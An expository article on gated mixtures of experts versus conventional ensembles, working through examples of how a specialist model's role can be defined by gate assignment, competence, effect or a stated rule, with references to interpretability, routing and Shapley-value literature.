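# Gated mixtures of specialist models, ensembles, and what an "explainable role" for each model can mean

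## Ensembles, gated mixtures and group-membership scores

A machine learning model learns from examples to predict an output, such as a diagnosis, from an input, such as a scan. Practitioners often train several models for one task and combine their predictions. A conventional ensemble uses the same combining rule for every input. In a gated mixture, which most of the literature calls a "mixture of experts", the input determines how much each model counts. People who build gated mixtures often say that these systems are easier to understand. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) credit them with "greater interpretability than conventional ensembles" because the system shows how much each model contributed.

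### Fixed weights and weights that depend on the input

Write f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₙ(x) for the predictions that n models make from an input x. A conventional ensemble typically outputs

F(x) = w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x) + … + wₙ fₙ(x),

where each w is a constant. Take two models that estimate the distance to the car ahead from a photograph. An engineer has trained one on daytime photographs and the other on night-time photographs. For a certain photograph the day model's estimate is 20 metres and the night model's is 30. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the ensemble's output is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 metres, and the weights stay at 0.5 whether or not the sun is up.

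The constants need not be equal. AdaBoost, a well-known method described in *Ensemble learning* (Polikar, 2009), gives a classifier (a model whose output is a category) a larger vote the smaller its training error. Each classifier's vote then has the same weight on every input. Some rules, such as a simple majority vote, use no weights. If three classifiers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. The majority does better because the models make their mistakes on different inputs, and no model needs to have its own subject. In bagging, another standard method, every model learns the whole task from a random resample of the same data, so it is hard to say what any particular model is for.

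A gated mixture replaces the constants with functions of the input:

F(x) = w₁(x) f₁(x) + w₂(x) f₂(x) + … + wₙ(x) fₙ(x),

where no weight is negative and the weights for any one input sum to 1. The component that computes them is the gate, and the complete models that it weights are the specialists. Suppose the gate gives the day model 0.9 and the night model 0.1 for a photograph taken at noon. With the same two estimates as before, the output is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 metres. For a photograph taken at dusk the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the same pair of estimates would then give 28 metres. The conventional ensemble's output would be 25 metres both times.

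Most gates first compute a raw score sᵢ for each model, which can be any number, and then apply the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Scores of 2.2 and 0 become 9.03 and 1 after the exponential, and 0.90 and 0.10 after the division. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the weights unchanged, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

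*Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) uses a gate in which each score is a weighted sum of the input's features, with separate coefficients for each model. With two models, both weights equal one half along a straight boundary, and the further an input lies from that boundary, the more one model dominates. The larger the difference between the two sets of coefficients, the more abrupt the change. If the two sets are identical, both weights are one half everywhere and the system is a fixed average again. An averaging ensemble is therefore mathematically a gated mixture whose gate does not use the input.

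Many authors class gated mixtures as a kind of ensemble. Polikar lists them beside bagging and AdaBoost, and separates methods that select a locally competent model from methods that fuse models trained across the whole input space. Lecture slides by Choe (2008) distinguish "static" committees, which combine outputs without reference to the input, from "dynamic" ones, which use the input to combine them. People who call gated mixtures more interpretable than ensembles are comparing them with static committees.

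### Where a group-membership score comes from

Statisticians read weights that sum to 1 as probabilities. They assume that every case belongs to one of n groups, that nobody has recorded which, and that wᵢ(x) is the probability of group i given the input. *Bayesian shrinkage in mixture of experts models*, a 2018 paper, uses the term "prior class membership probabilities". Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, give a simulated example with 200 people, two groups and a single input, the person's sex. Group 2 contains 85 of the 102 men and 23 of the 98 women. The odds of belonging to group 2 are therefore 5 to 1 for men and about 0.3 to 1 for women, a ratio of roughly 16. The fitted gate has one coefficient for sex, 2.79, and exp(2.79) is about 16, so the gate can be read as a statement of how group membership depends on sex.

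Such a score can come from a gate trained as a classifier. *Mixture of experts surrogate model for the homogenization of open-porous materials* (2026) describes a small neural network with one softmax output per specialist. The researchers train the specialists first, then train the gate while they either freeze the specialists or keep adjusting them.

When data are labelled, the labels can define the groups. Pavlitska and colleagues trained one object detector on 27,971 daytime driving images and another on the same number of night-time images. They then trained the gate in two ways. In one version, the gate learns to predict the time-of-day label, so its output estimates whether an image was taken by day or by night. In the other, it learns only to reduce detection errors, so it may send a night image to the daytime detector. A label can also be the gate's input. In the vowel-recognition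 experiments in Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991), one gate received only the speaker's category (man, woman or child), while the specialists received only the sound frequencies.

An algorithm can look for groups in unlabelled data by clustering similar inputs. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) sorted documents into clusters by their vocabulary and trained a separate language model on each cluster. To continue a text, the system measures the distance d from the text so far to each cluster's centre and weights that cluster's model in proportion to exp(−d²/T). The engineers choose the constant T, called the temperature; 0.1 worked well in most of their tests. Suppose the squared distances to two centres are 0.1 and 0.3. At T = 0.1 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, but at T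 = 1 they are 0.55 and 0.45. The distances are the same in both cases, so some of the apparent confidence in a group-membership score can come from the settings.

The meaning of "group" also depends on how the gate is trained. In *Mixtures of Experts*, a set of lecture notes, Hinton warns that each cluster should contain cases in which a single local model can capture how the output depends on the input, rather than inputs that are similar to each other. Two photographs that look nothing alike may therefore belong in the same cluster. A weight of 0.9 from a gate trained on day and night labels is an estimate about the time of day. The same weight from a gate trained on prediction error is closer to a forecast of which specialist will do well, and the inputs that share it may have no everyday name.

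### The weight before the outcome and the responsibility after it

A forecast of that kind can turn out wrong. Write gᵢ(x) for the mixing weight, which the gate computes from the input alone, and pᵢ(y | x) for the probability that specialist i gave to the outcome y that then occurred. Bayes' rule combines them into the responsibility:

hᵢ(x, y) = gᵢ(x) pᵢ(y | x) / [g₁(x) p₁(y | x) + … + gₙ(x) pₙ(y | x)].

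Jordan and Jacobs call g the prior probability and h the posterior probability. A specialist has a high responsibility if the gate gave it a high weight, if it predicted the outcome well compared with the others, or both.

In the noon photograph example, the weights were 0.9 and 0.1 and the estimates were 20 and 30 metres. We now treat each estimate as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and assume that a laser measures the true distance afterwards.

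| Measured distance | Weight of day model, g | Responsibility of day model, h | Responsibility of night model, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 25 m | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30 m | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 60 m | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the measured distance is 30 metres, the day model missed by 10 metres, or 2.5 standard deviations, so its curve is only exp(−3.125) = 0.044 times as high there as at its peak. The night model was exactly right, so its relative height is 1. The day model's responsibility is 0.9 × 0.044 / (0.9 × 0.044 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.28. The night model's is therefore 0.72, although the gate had given it a weight of only 0.1. At 25 metres both models missed by the same amount, so the measurement is not evidence for either over the other, and the responsibilities equal the gate's weights.

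A specialist can receive high responsibility for a poor prediction, because responsibility only ranks the specialists against one another. In the 60-metre row, the night model missed by 30 metres and still receives practically all the responsibility because the day model missed by 40.

Since h depends on the outcome, it can be computed only for training data and past cases whose results are known. A system in use has only g. Jacobs's handout *Mixtures-of-Experts* (2008) describes the learning rule used in training, which raises a specialist's score when h is greater than g and lowers it when h is less than g.

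### The 1991 paper

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described the design that most later work cites, a system of several small networks and a softmax gate. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter trace closely related statistical models to work on switching regressions in 1972. An earlier system, published by Hampshire and Waibel in 1989, handled tasks whose division into parts was known beforehand, whereas Jacobs and colleagues wanted their system to find the division itself. They were trying to reduce interference, which occurs when one network has to learn several subtasks and adjusting it for one tends to make it worse at another.

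"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" reports a test of a gated mixture on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, with 50 speakers used for training and 25 for testing. The input was two resonant frequencies of the voice, and each specialist could only draw a straight line between classes. Mixtures of four and of eight specialists classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, as did ordinary single networks, but the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the data. In one run that the paper plots, one specialist came to separate the vowels of "heed" and "hid", while two others shared the remaining pair. Nobody had labelled those pairs as subtasks. The division was easy to see as it emerged because straight lines are easy to plot, so its visibility owed as much to the simplicity of the specialists as to the gate.

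### Blending the specialists or choosing one

The 1991 diagram does not show a weighted sum. It shows a switch that picks one specialist at random, with the weights as probabilities. For the noon photograph such a switch would output 20 metres nine times in ten and 30 metres otherwise. The long-run average is 21 metres, the same as the weighted sum, though no single output is ever 21. (To score the vowel test, Jacobs and colleagues used the weighted average after all.)

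Soft gating means blending the outputs, and hard gating means using only one. Blending can produce an answer that matches no specialist's output. Hinton's lecture gives the example of the Canadian dollar the day after a referendum in Quebec, when it might be worth 70 cents or 75 depending on the result. An even blend gives 72.5, which fits neither result. He suggests outputting the whole distribution, with its two peaks. Hard gating avoids this problem and lets an observer attribute the answer to one model, but a slight change in the input near the point where the gate switches models can make the output jump, for example from 20 metres to 30.

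Some systems use both blending and selection. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes one that blends components during training, when the learning method needs smooth changes, and afterwards uses only the highest-scoring component, for efficiency and interpretability. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a common intermediate form, which keeps the k highest scores and applies the softmax only to those. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the full softmax gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Keeping only the top two changes their weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the system doesn't need to run the other two components.

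### Whole models and layers of a language model

That saving explains why the largest language models use the technique, but their gates weight blocks within a model rather than complete models. A Transformer, the neural-network design behind most such models, passes each token of text (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers. Many of these layers contain a feed-forward network, a block that transforms the token's internal representation. As *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes, some or all layers replace this single network with several parallel ones, called experts, and a gate called a router activates a few of them and adds up their weighted outputs. The router is usually very simple. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a single linear map from the token's representation to one score per expert is standard in models with openly released parameters.

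The formula is the same weighted sum, but with many more experts and selections. *Tying the Loop* (2026) counts 128 experts in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2. A hypothetical model that picks 8 experts in each of 40 layers would make 320 selections for a single token. Some designs add shared experts, which have no gate-defined territory because they process every token. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes shared experts as capturing common features while the routed ones learn specialised features.

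An engineer can run the night detector from Pavlitska and colleagues' system alone and count its mistakes. An expert inside a layer cannot be tested this way, because its output is a list of numbers for later layers to transform, not a prediction. Pavlitska and colleagues give this as a reason for studying mixtures of complete models, arguing that clear interpretability is hard to achieve when behaviour is spread across internal layers. The difference does not depend on size or subject matter. The specialists of Gururangan and colleagues are language models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters each, and any one of them can continue a text without the others.

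## What an "explainable role" can mean

An engineer who can run each specialist alone can also check claims about it. The claim "N is the night model" can mean that the system uses N for night images, that N is the best model on them, that N changes the system's output on them, or that someone can explain how N makes its predictions. Any of these can be true while the others are false. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that questions such as "What does this head do?" (a head is a small part of a Transformer) don't specify what the researcher wants to find out, and that researchers should state the quantity they want to estimate and the kind of intervention they have in mind.

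### Four senses of "role"

Let A be a group of inputs, such as night images. A model's role by assignment on A is its average mixing weight there:

aᵢ(A) = the average of wᵢ(x) over all inputs x in A.

A high value supports the claim that the system uses this model for night images. Anyone with access to the gate can compute the value without knowing any correct answers.

Role by competence does require correct answers. Let eᵢ(A) be the average error of model i on A when it works alone. The model has a role by competence on A if

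eᵢ(A) < eⱼ(A) for every other model j.

The sentence describing the model's role is then "it is the best of these models on night images". This definition does not involve the gate, so the sentence could be true of models that nobody has combined.

For role by effect, an engineer compares the system's output F(x) with F₋ᵢ(x), the output after removing model i:

cᵢ(x) = F(x) − F₋ᵢ(x).

Comparing the system's output with and without a model supports the sentence "the model changes the output by so much on this image". If the engineer compares errors instead, the sentence becomes "without this model, the system would make larger errors on night images". Either way, the engineer must first decide what counts as removal. In the noon photograph example, the day model's estimate of 20 metres had a weight of 0.9 and the night model's estimate of 30 metres had a weight of 0.1, which gave 21 metres.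 If the engineer removes the night model and gives its weight to the day model, the output is 20 metres, so the night model's effect is 1 metre. If the engineer replaces the night model's estimate with zero and keeps the weights, the output is 18 metres and the effect is 3 metres.

A role by rule is a statement r that a person can follow from input to output, and its quality depends on how often r(x) equals the model's output fᵢ(x). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Agreement is 100 per cent because the rule is the model. A rule written afterwards to describe a neural network will normally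 agree with it less often, so the description should say that the network "usually" follows the rule.

### A night model that is worse at night

Suppose engineers test the two distance models, D and N, and record how many metres each misses by on average. The gate uses hard gating.

| | Day images | Night images |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of D | 5 | 8 |
| Average error of N | 12 | 9 |
| Model that the gate uses | D | N |

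N has a role by assignment on night images, where its weight is always 1. It has no role by competence, because D is better at night as well. N does have an effect, but it is harmful. If the engineers removed N and let D handle every image, the error at night would fall from 9 metres to 8. With equal numbers of day and night images, the average error would fall from 7 metres to 6.5.

The mistake is easy to make because N does better at night than by day. An engineer who tests only N will see that it performs best on the images it is meant for. Economists would say that N has a comparative advantage at night, and they recommend dividing work on that basis even when one worker is better at everything. This advice depends on the better worker's time being scarce, but D can process every image. It would apply if N needed much less compute, but then the accurate description of N would be "the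 model that needs less compute". A gate that learns only to predict the time of day will make this mistake, and its training won't reveal the problem because it never involves the specialists' errors.

Pavlitska and colleagues report a milder case with real detectors, measured by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them. On test images with no recorded time of day, the gate over one pair of large detectors spread its weight broadly across both. The mixture scored 74.38 on these images, while the day detector alone scored 76.26 and the night detector 67.81, so the system would have done better by ignoring the night detector. On ordinary night images, assignment matched competence, as the gate favoured the night detector, which scored 54.79 against the day detector's 50.40.

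Commercial "LLM routers" are hard gates over complete language models. They send each question to one model, mainly to save money. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, by Wang, White and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs (2026), tested six such products in 14 settings on 800 questions. No router beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost, and one fell more than 10 percentage points short. Most sent nearly all the questions from any one source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. The router that sorted most strictly by source, vLLM Semantic Router, finished 1.0 point below random choice, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Its log would show a tidy division of subjects among models, but that division brought no measurable gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues think large rosters offer little because the models differ more in overall ability than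 in which subjects they are good at.

### Other ways in which the senses come apart

If a third distance model, R, misses by 4 metres on rainy images and D misses by 6, R has a role by competence on those images. But if the gate always gives R a weight of 0, R has no effect on the mixture's output. Routers for language models can also leave competence unused. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports that when only one or a few of the available models answer a question correctly, current routers often fail to pick one of them. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), routers choose the model with the best overall record far more often than the others, although correct answers to hard questions are spread more evenly. Averaged over 12 routers, the rate of choosing a wrong model was 5.3 to 12.1 times as high on hard questions as on easy ones. Some of this unused competence may be luck, because role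 by competence depends on average error over a group of questions, and a model that alone gets one question right need not be the best on similar ones.

A model can also be useful without being the best at anything. Suppose that at night D always overestimates the distance by 8 metres and N always underestimates it by 9. If the gate weights them equally, the system is off by 0.5 metres. N is the worse model, but removing it would raise the error to 8 metres.

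In a language model, the router can select an expert that has little effect on the prediction. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict an expert's effect. At 200 token positions for each combination of statistic, layer and model, they removed the active expert that the statistic ranked highest, then the one it ranked lowest, and compared the damage to the prediction of the next token. Across 60 combinations in three models, no statistic reliably predicted the effect, including how often the router picks an expert. In one of the models, OLMoE, removing seven of the eight experts the router had selected in an early or middle layer lowered the typical probability of the correct next token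 by less than 8 per cent. The one exception was OLMoE's last layer, where an expert's weight on the particular token did predict its effect.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) notes that experts that never receive the same tokens can still learn similar functions, so they may be interchangeable. Dividing a network into modules doesn't guarantee that they will specialise, either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that modules in small networks could be highly separate in structure but show little or no specialisation on any of three measures.

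A component can have a large effect even if no one can state the rule it follows. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference. The same three stood out whether the researchers ran the model on web pages, mathematics or computer code, so they can't be described as specialists in one subject. Su and colleagues propose that these experts produce extremely large values that help the model concentrate its attention on certain tokens. This explains why removing them does so much damage, but a person can't use it to work out what an expert will output for a given token.

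### Lipton's and Rudin's accounts of interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word means. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information but may not show how the model works. Transparency can apply at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training algorithm is transparent if people understand its behaviour, for instance by proving that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, heat maps laid over an image and lists of similar past cases.

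Only a role by rule makes a specialist itself transparent, and only if the rule is short. Lipton observes that an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A role by assignment makes only the weighting step transparent. If somebody names a specialist the "night model" after seeing where its weights are high, the name is a post-hoc explanation. Most of what people learn by removing a component is also post-hoc explanation, although Lipton concedes that the boundary between this and transparency is not sharp.

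Role by competence fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is an ordinary test score, which anyone can measure on an opaque model by comparing its predictions with correct answers. In Lipton's account, people ask for interpretability when such scores are not enough. Proof that N is the best night model may be a good reason to use N, but it does not provide the interpretability they want.

Rudin goes further and rejects post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. Rudin writes that an explanation, in common usage, is a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, so people cannot trust the explanation. Even when the two models agree, they may use different information. To explain COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending,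 journalists at ProPublica built a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not.

Rudin proposes building models that people can understand directly instead. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that governments could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Lipton warns that demanding transparency can exclude systems that would outperform people, and that winning doctors' trust with simple models might conflict with improving health care. The two positions conflict only where an opaque model is more accurate, and Rudin reports never having come across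 a high-stakes application that needed one.

Pavlitska and colleagues cite Rudin when they call their mixture inherently interpretable. The weights satisfy Rudin's demand for faithfulness, because the system actually uses them. But the largest detectors have 71.3 million parameters each, and nobody can follow how they turn an image into boxes. Rudin's criticism of heat maps also applies to the weights. A heat map shows which part of a picture a network relied on, and Rudin prints two that look essentially the same, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. Similarly, a weight of 0.9 shows which detector the system relied on, but not what that detector did with the image.

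### Whether a role needs a name, permanence and a single holder

The phrase "night model" suggests a role that has a short name, stays the same and belongs to one model. The roles of real components often lack one of these properties.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, examined experts that have no obvious name. For each expert, they found the 20 text features that best predicted the router's choice and grouped them by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one subject, its features would all fall into one cluster, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The average in gpt-oss-20b was 11.3, which is far from a single subject but somewhat more focused than chance. They then wrote descriptions that listed several unrelated features and asked a language model to predict from them when the router would pick the expert. These descriptions scored 0.49, compared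 with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens that the expert usually receives. An expert therefore doesn't need a name if a longer description lets a reader predict when the router will pick it, though a score of 0.49 leaves much unexplained.

Herbst and colleagues had more success with one-sentence labels, such as one about closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They based each label on the 20 passages in which the expert's contribution was largest, so a label may leave out what the expert does in other passages. They advise readers to treat the labels as tentative. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), however, reports that deeper layers use nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs. Where this is true, an expert has no distinct group of inputs that even a long description could identify.

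Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight versions of the pair of detectors, with different network designs and starting points, so we can check whether each detector's role is permanent. In all eight, the day detector was better by day and the night detector was better at night. On images with no recorded time of day, the better detector depended on the version. The day detector led by 76.26 to 67.81 in the large version described above, but the night detector led by 59.60 to 56.33 in the smallest one. A role such as "better on undated images" can therefore be explainable for one version of a system without being permanent, provided that someone measures it again after each change.

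The day detector's role is not exclusive. The gate also gives it most of the weight at dawn and dusk, where it is again the better of the two detectors. It also shares daytime images with the night detector, which still drew about three boxes per image there that the day detector did not. "Mainly day and twilight" is still a good explanation of where the system uses the day detector. Exclusivity matters when someone wants to blame a single model for a mistake, because a blended output may depend on both.

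### What developers, affected people and auditors need

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, stresses that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks particular knowledge. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six parties to a machine learning system, including its creators, its examiners and the people subject to its decisions. One of their examples is a lender that uses a model to assess loan applications. Suppose this lender uses a gated mixture with one specialist for employees and another for the self-employed, and it refuses a self-employed applicant who would have repaid.

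The developer who traces the error can begin with the weights, which show which specialist the system used, and then run both specialists on the application. If the unused specialist would have approved the loan, the gate may be at fault, but if both would have refused it, a better gate will not help. Pavlitska and colleagues have this kind of attribution in mind when they define interpretability. But a repair changes the system, so the developer ultimately needs to know the role by effect, which is whether replacing this specialist or changing its weight would have changed the decision. Competence over many cases then shows whether the change would do more good than harm.

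Telling an applicant that the specialist model for the self-employed handled the case is of little use. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, and that other people subject to decisions may want to challenge them. Lipton adds that a useful explanation must contain claims that someone could disprove, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they do. Naming the specialist meets this standard only when the applicant is not self-employed and can prove it. Otherwise the applicant needs a rule, such as "we refuse anyone who has missed three payments in a year".

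Lenders may object that applicants who know the rule will game it. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only real improvements in creditworthiness, so gaming it would do no harm. Rudin also notes that it is unclear whether European data protection law requires the explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

An auditor should ask for competence and assignment together. If the columns of the error table stood for two groups of applicants instead of day and night, the second group would get an average error of 9 even though the lender already owned a model with an error of 8. Neither the weights alone nor the system's overall accuracy would reveal this. Tomsett and colleagues add that an examiner who investigates a past decision needs the explanation as it was at the time. The lender must therefore store explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly.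 Reproducing them in a gated mixture requires keeping the old gate as well as the old specialists.

These pairings are only a starting point. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting readers by their function confuses what people know with what they need. A rejected applicant may be a statistician who wants error rates for each group, and an auditor may have no technical training and want a rule in plain words. Only tests with people can show whether either of them understands the answer.

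## What conventional ensembles explain and what a gate adds

Developers, applicants and auditors can also ask about each model's role in a conventional ensemble, and some answers are easy to find. If an ensemble averages the day model's output of 20 metres and the night model's output of 30, exactly 10 of the resulting 25 metres come from the day model and 15 from the night model. Pavlitska and colleagues count this kind of information in favour of gated mixtures, but conventional ensembles provide it too, so the advantage they describe must come from something else.

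### Averaging and bagging

In an average of n models, each model's role by assignment is 1/n on night images, on day images and on everything else. Its effect does vary. If an engineer removes model i and averages the rest, the output changes by

F(x) − F₋ᵢ(x) = [fᵢ(x) − F₋ᵢ(x)] / n,

so a model has the largest effect where it disagrees most with the others. An engineer might find that one model disagrees mainly at night and describe its role that way.

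In a bagged ensemble, such a finding would probably not survive retraining. The members' training data differ only by chance, so each member is equally likely to do best on night images. If the seventeenth model does best in one run, a different model may do best in another run with different random numbers. The engineer can explain how the members work together. Merz and Pazzani cite a proof by Perrone and Cooper that if the models' errors are independent and average zero, adding models can make the error of the average as small as one likes. If 16 such models each have a typical error of 4 metres, their average has a typical error of 1 metre. Each member helps by adding another independent estimate, and any other member could take its place. Real models' errors are usually correlated, so Perrone and Cooper also derived unequal weights.

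### Boosting

Boosting gives its models different roles. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *BPE*, describe it as reducing bias by repeatedly correcting residuals, the errors left by the earlier models. Suppose the true distance is 30 metres and the first model predicts 24. The second model, trained to predict the 6-metre shortfall, outputs 4. The third outputs 1.5 of the remaining 2, so the ensemble predicts 29.5 metres.

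The second model's job is easy to state, but predicting what the first model missed makes no sense without the first model. The second model would place the car 4 metres away if it ran alone, so it has no role by competence even though its effect is useful.

The job isn't defined by a group of inputs either. If the first model fails mainly in fog, much of what the second learns will be about fog. AdaBoost encourages this by making the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong count more in training each new one. The finished system still uses the second model on clear days, with the same weight as in fog.

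### Stacking and Bayesian model averaging

Stacking chooses the weights by testing the models together. *Stacked Regressions* (Breiman, 1996) used the non-negative weights that gave the combination the smallest squared error on data held out from training. The weights therefore depend on how the models' errors are related. Suppose models A and B have typical errors of 4 metres with a correlation of 0.9, and C has a typical error of 5 metres that is uncorrelated with theirs. If the errors average zero and the weights must sum to 1, the best weights are 0.31 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.38 for C. C gets the largest weight despite being the least accurate, because A and B tend to make the same errors.

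Bayesian model averaging starts from a different question. It assumes that one of the models generated all of the data, and computes the probability that it was model i:

P(model i | data) ∝ P(data | model i) × P(model i).

These probabilities become the weights. They concern the whole dataset, although they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as group-membership scores do. A weight of 0.9 for the day model would mean that it is probably the true model of every photograph, including those taken at night. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the method "soft model selection". Minka was responding to a comparison by Domingos in which the method had performed worst, and argued that this result was unsurprising because people had mistaken the method for a way of combining models.

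Bayesian model averaging and stacking can weight the same two models very differently. Suppose there are 60 day images and 40 night images. On every day image, the day model D assigns the true distance twice the probability that the night model N does, and on every night image the reverse is true. With equal prior probabilities, Bayesian model averaging favours D by 2⁶⁰ to 2⁴⁰, or about a million to one. If stacking instead maximises the average logarithm of the combined probability, it gives D the weight w that maximises 0.6 ln(1 + w) + 0.4 ln(2 − w), which is 0.8. A gate that receives the time of day as an input can do better than any constant weight.

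| Method | Weight of D on day images | Weight of D on night images |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Stacking | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gate that knows the time of day | 1 | 0 |

In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) prove that when the models' predictions are clearly separated, a model's stacking weight is approximately the probability that it is the best one on a random case. In the example, D is best on 60 per cent of images. Its stacking weight would be 0.60 if the better model on each image gave the true distance 100 times the probability that the other did, instead of twice. When predictions are more alike, the approximation fails. Yao and colleagues construct a case in which a model is best a quarter of the time but gets a weight of zero. Even when the approximation is good, the weight measures only how often D is best, not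 when.

The list of candidate models can also change the weights. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), adding a second copy of one model to a list of eight doubled that model's total weight in Bayesian model averaging but left the stacked prediction unchanged. A model's weight in Bayesian model averaging is therefore a poor description of its role, because duplicating the model can raise the weight without changing what the model does.

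### Recovering contributions with Shapley values

Engineers can also measure contributions after the predictions have been made. The simplest way is to remove each model in turn, but the result depends on which other models remain. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperate, deals with this by considering smaller teams as well. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, adapt it to averages of forecasts. Let mₛ be the average gain in accuracy from adding model i to s of the other models. The model's importance is then

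φᵢ = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ₋₁) / (n − 1).

The usual Shapley value also includes m₀, the gain from adding the model to an empty ensemble. Kim and colleagues leave it out because an empty ensemble has no forecast accuracy to compare with, so their scores only approximate Shapley values.

At night, the errors of the earlier pair of models nearly cancel, because D is 8 metres too high and N is 9 metres too low. If we add a third model, T, that is 7 metres too high, the average of the three is 2 metres too high. Without N, the average would be 7.5 metres too high, so removing N increases the error by 5.5 metres.

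| Model | Error alone | Gain when it joins the other two | Importance, φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | +8 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| T | +7 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| N | −9 | +5.5 | 6.1 |

N is the least accurate model but by far the most important, because it is the only one that errs on the low side. The most accurate model, T, is the least important. D and T both have positive importance, even though removing either one would improve the average, because each helps greatly when paired with N alone.

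Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. For Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, the least accurate of nine models was the most important because it was the only one that had predicted too many deaths. But over 109 weeks and all 50 states, the more accurate of ten models were generally also the more important. Five of the ten had negative importance scores when the researchers removed one model from the full set, but only two did when they considered all the smaller groups of models. An engineer who reports a model's contribution therefore has to specify which comparison produced the number. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) provides software for both calculations, intended for organisers who combine forecasts from many teams.

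In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) study classifiers that vote. They interpret a model's Shapley value on one case as the probability that it casts the deciding vote when the models join in random order, and they calculate separate values for correct and incorrect decisions. In an ensemble of 1,000 small neural networks, the larger networks tended to have higher values for both, so a high value can indicate that a model is influential without showing whether its influence is good. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical because n models can form 2ⁿ possible teams, so they use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of n.

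An engineer could average the values for separate cases over night images alone and establish a member's role by effect there. The members of a conventional ensemble can therefore have known effects on specific groups of cases. But these calculations need correct answers, which are available only for past cases, and the ensemble still gives N the same weight at noon as at midnight.

### Systems between the two kinds

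Some systems train each member on a separate group of data but ignore the groups when combining the members. *Cross-Cluster Weighted Forests* (Ramchandran, Mukherjee and Parmigiani, 2021) divides the training data into clusters of similar inputs and trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each cluster. Every forest then predicts on all the training data, and stacking finds one fixed weight per forest. The weights do not depend on the input, so this is a conventional ensemble. The label "the forest for cluster 3" describes that forest's training data correctly, but the system also uses the forest on inputs from clusters 1 and 2.

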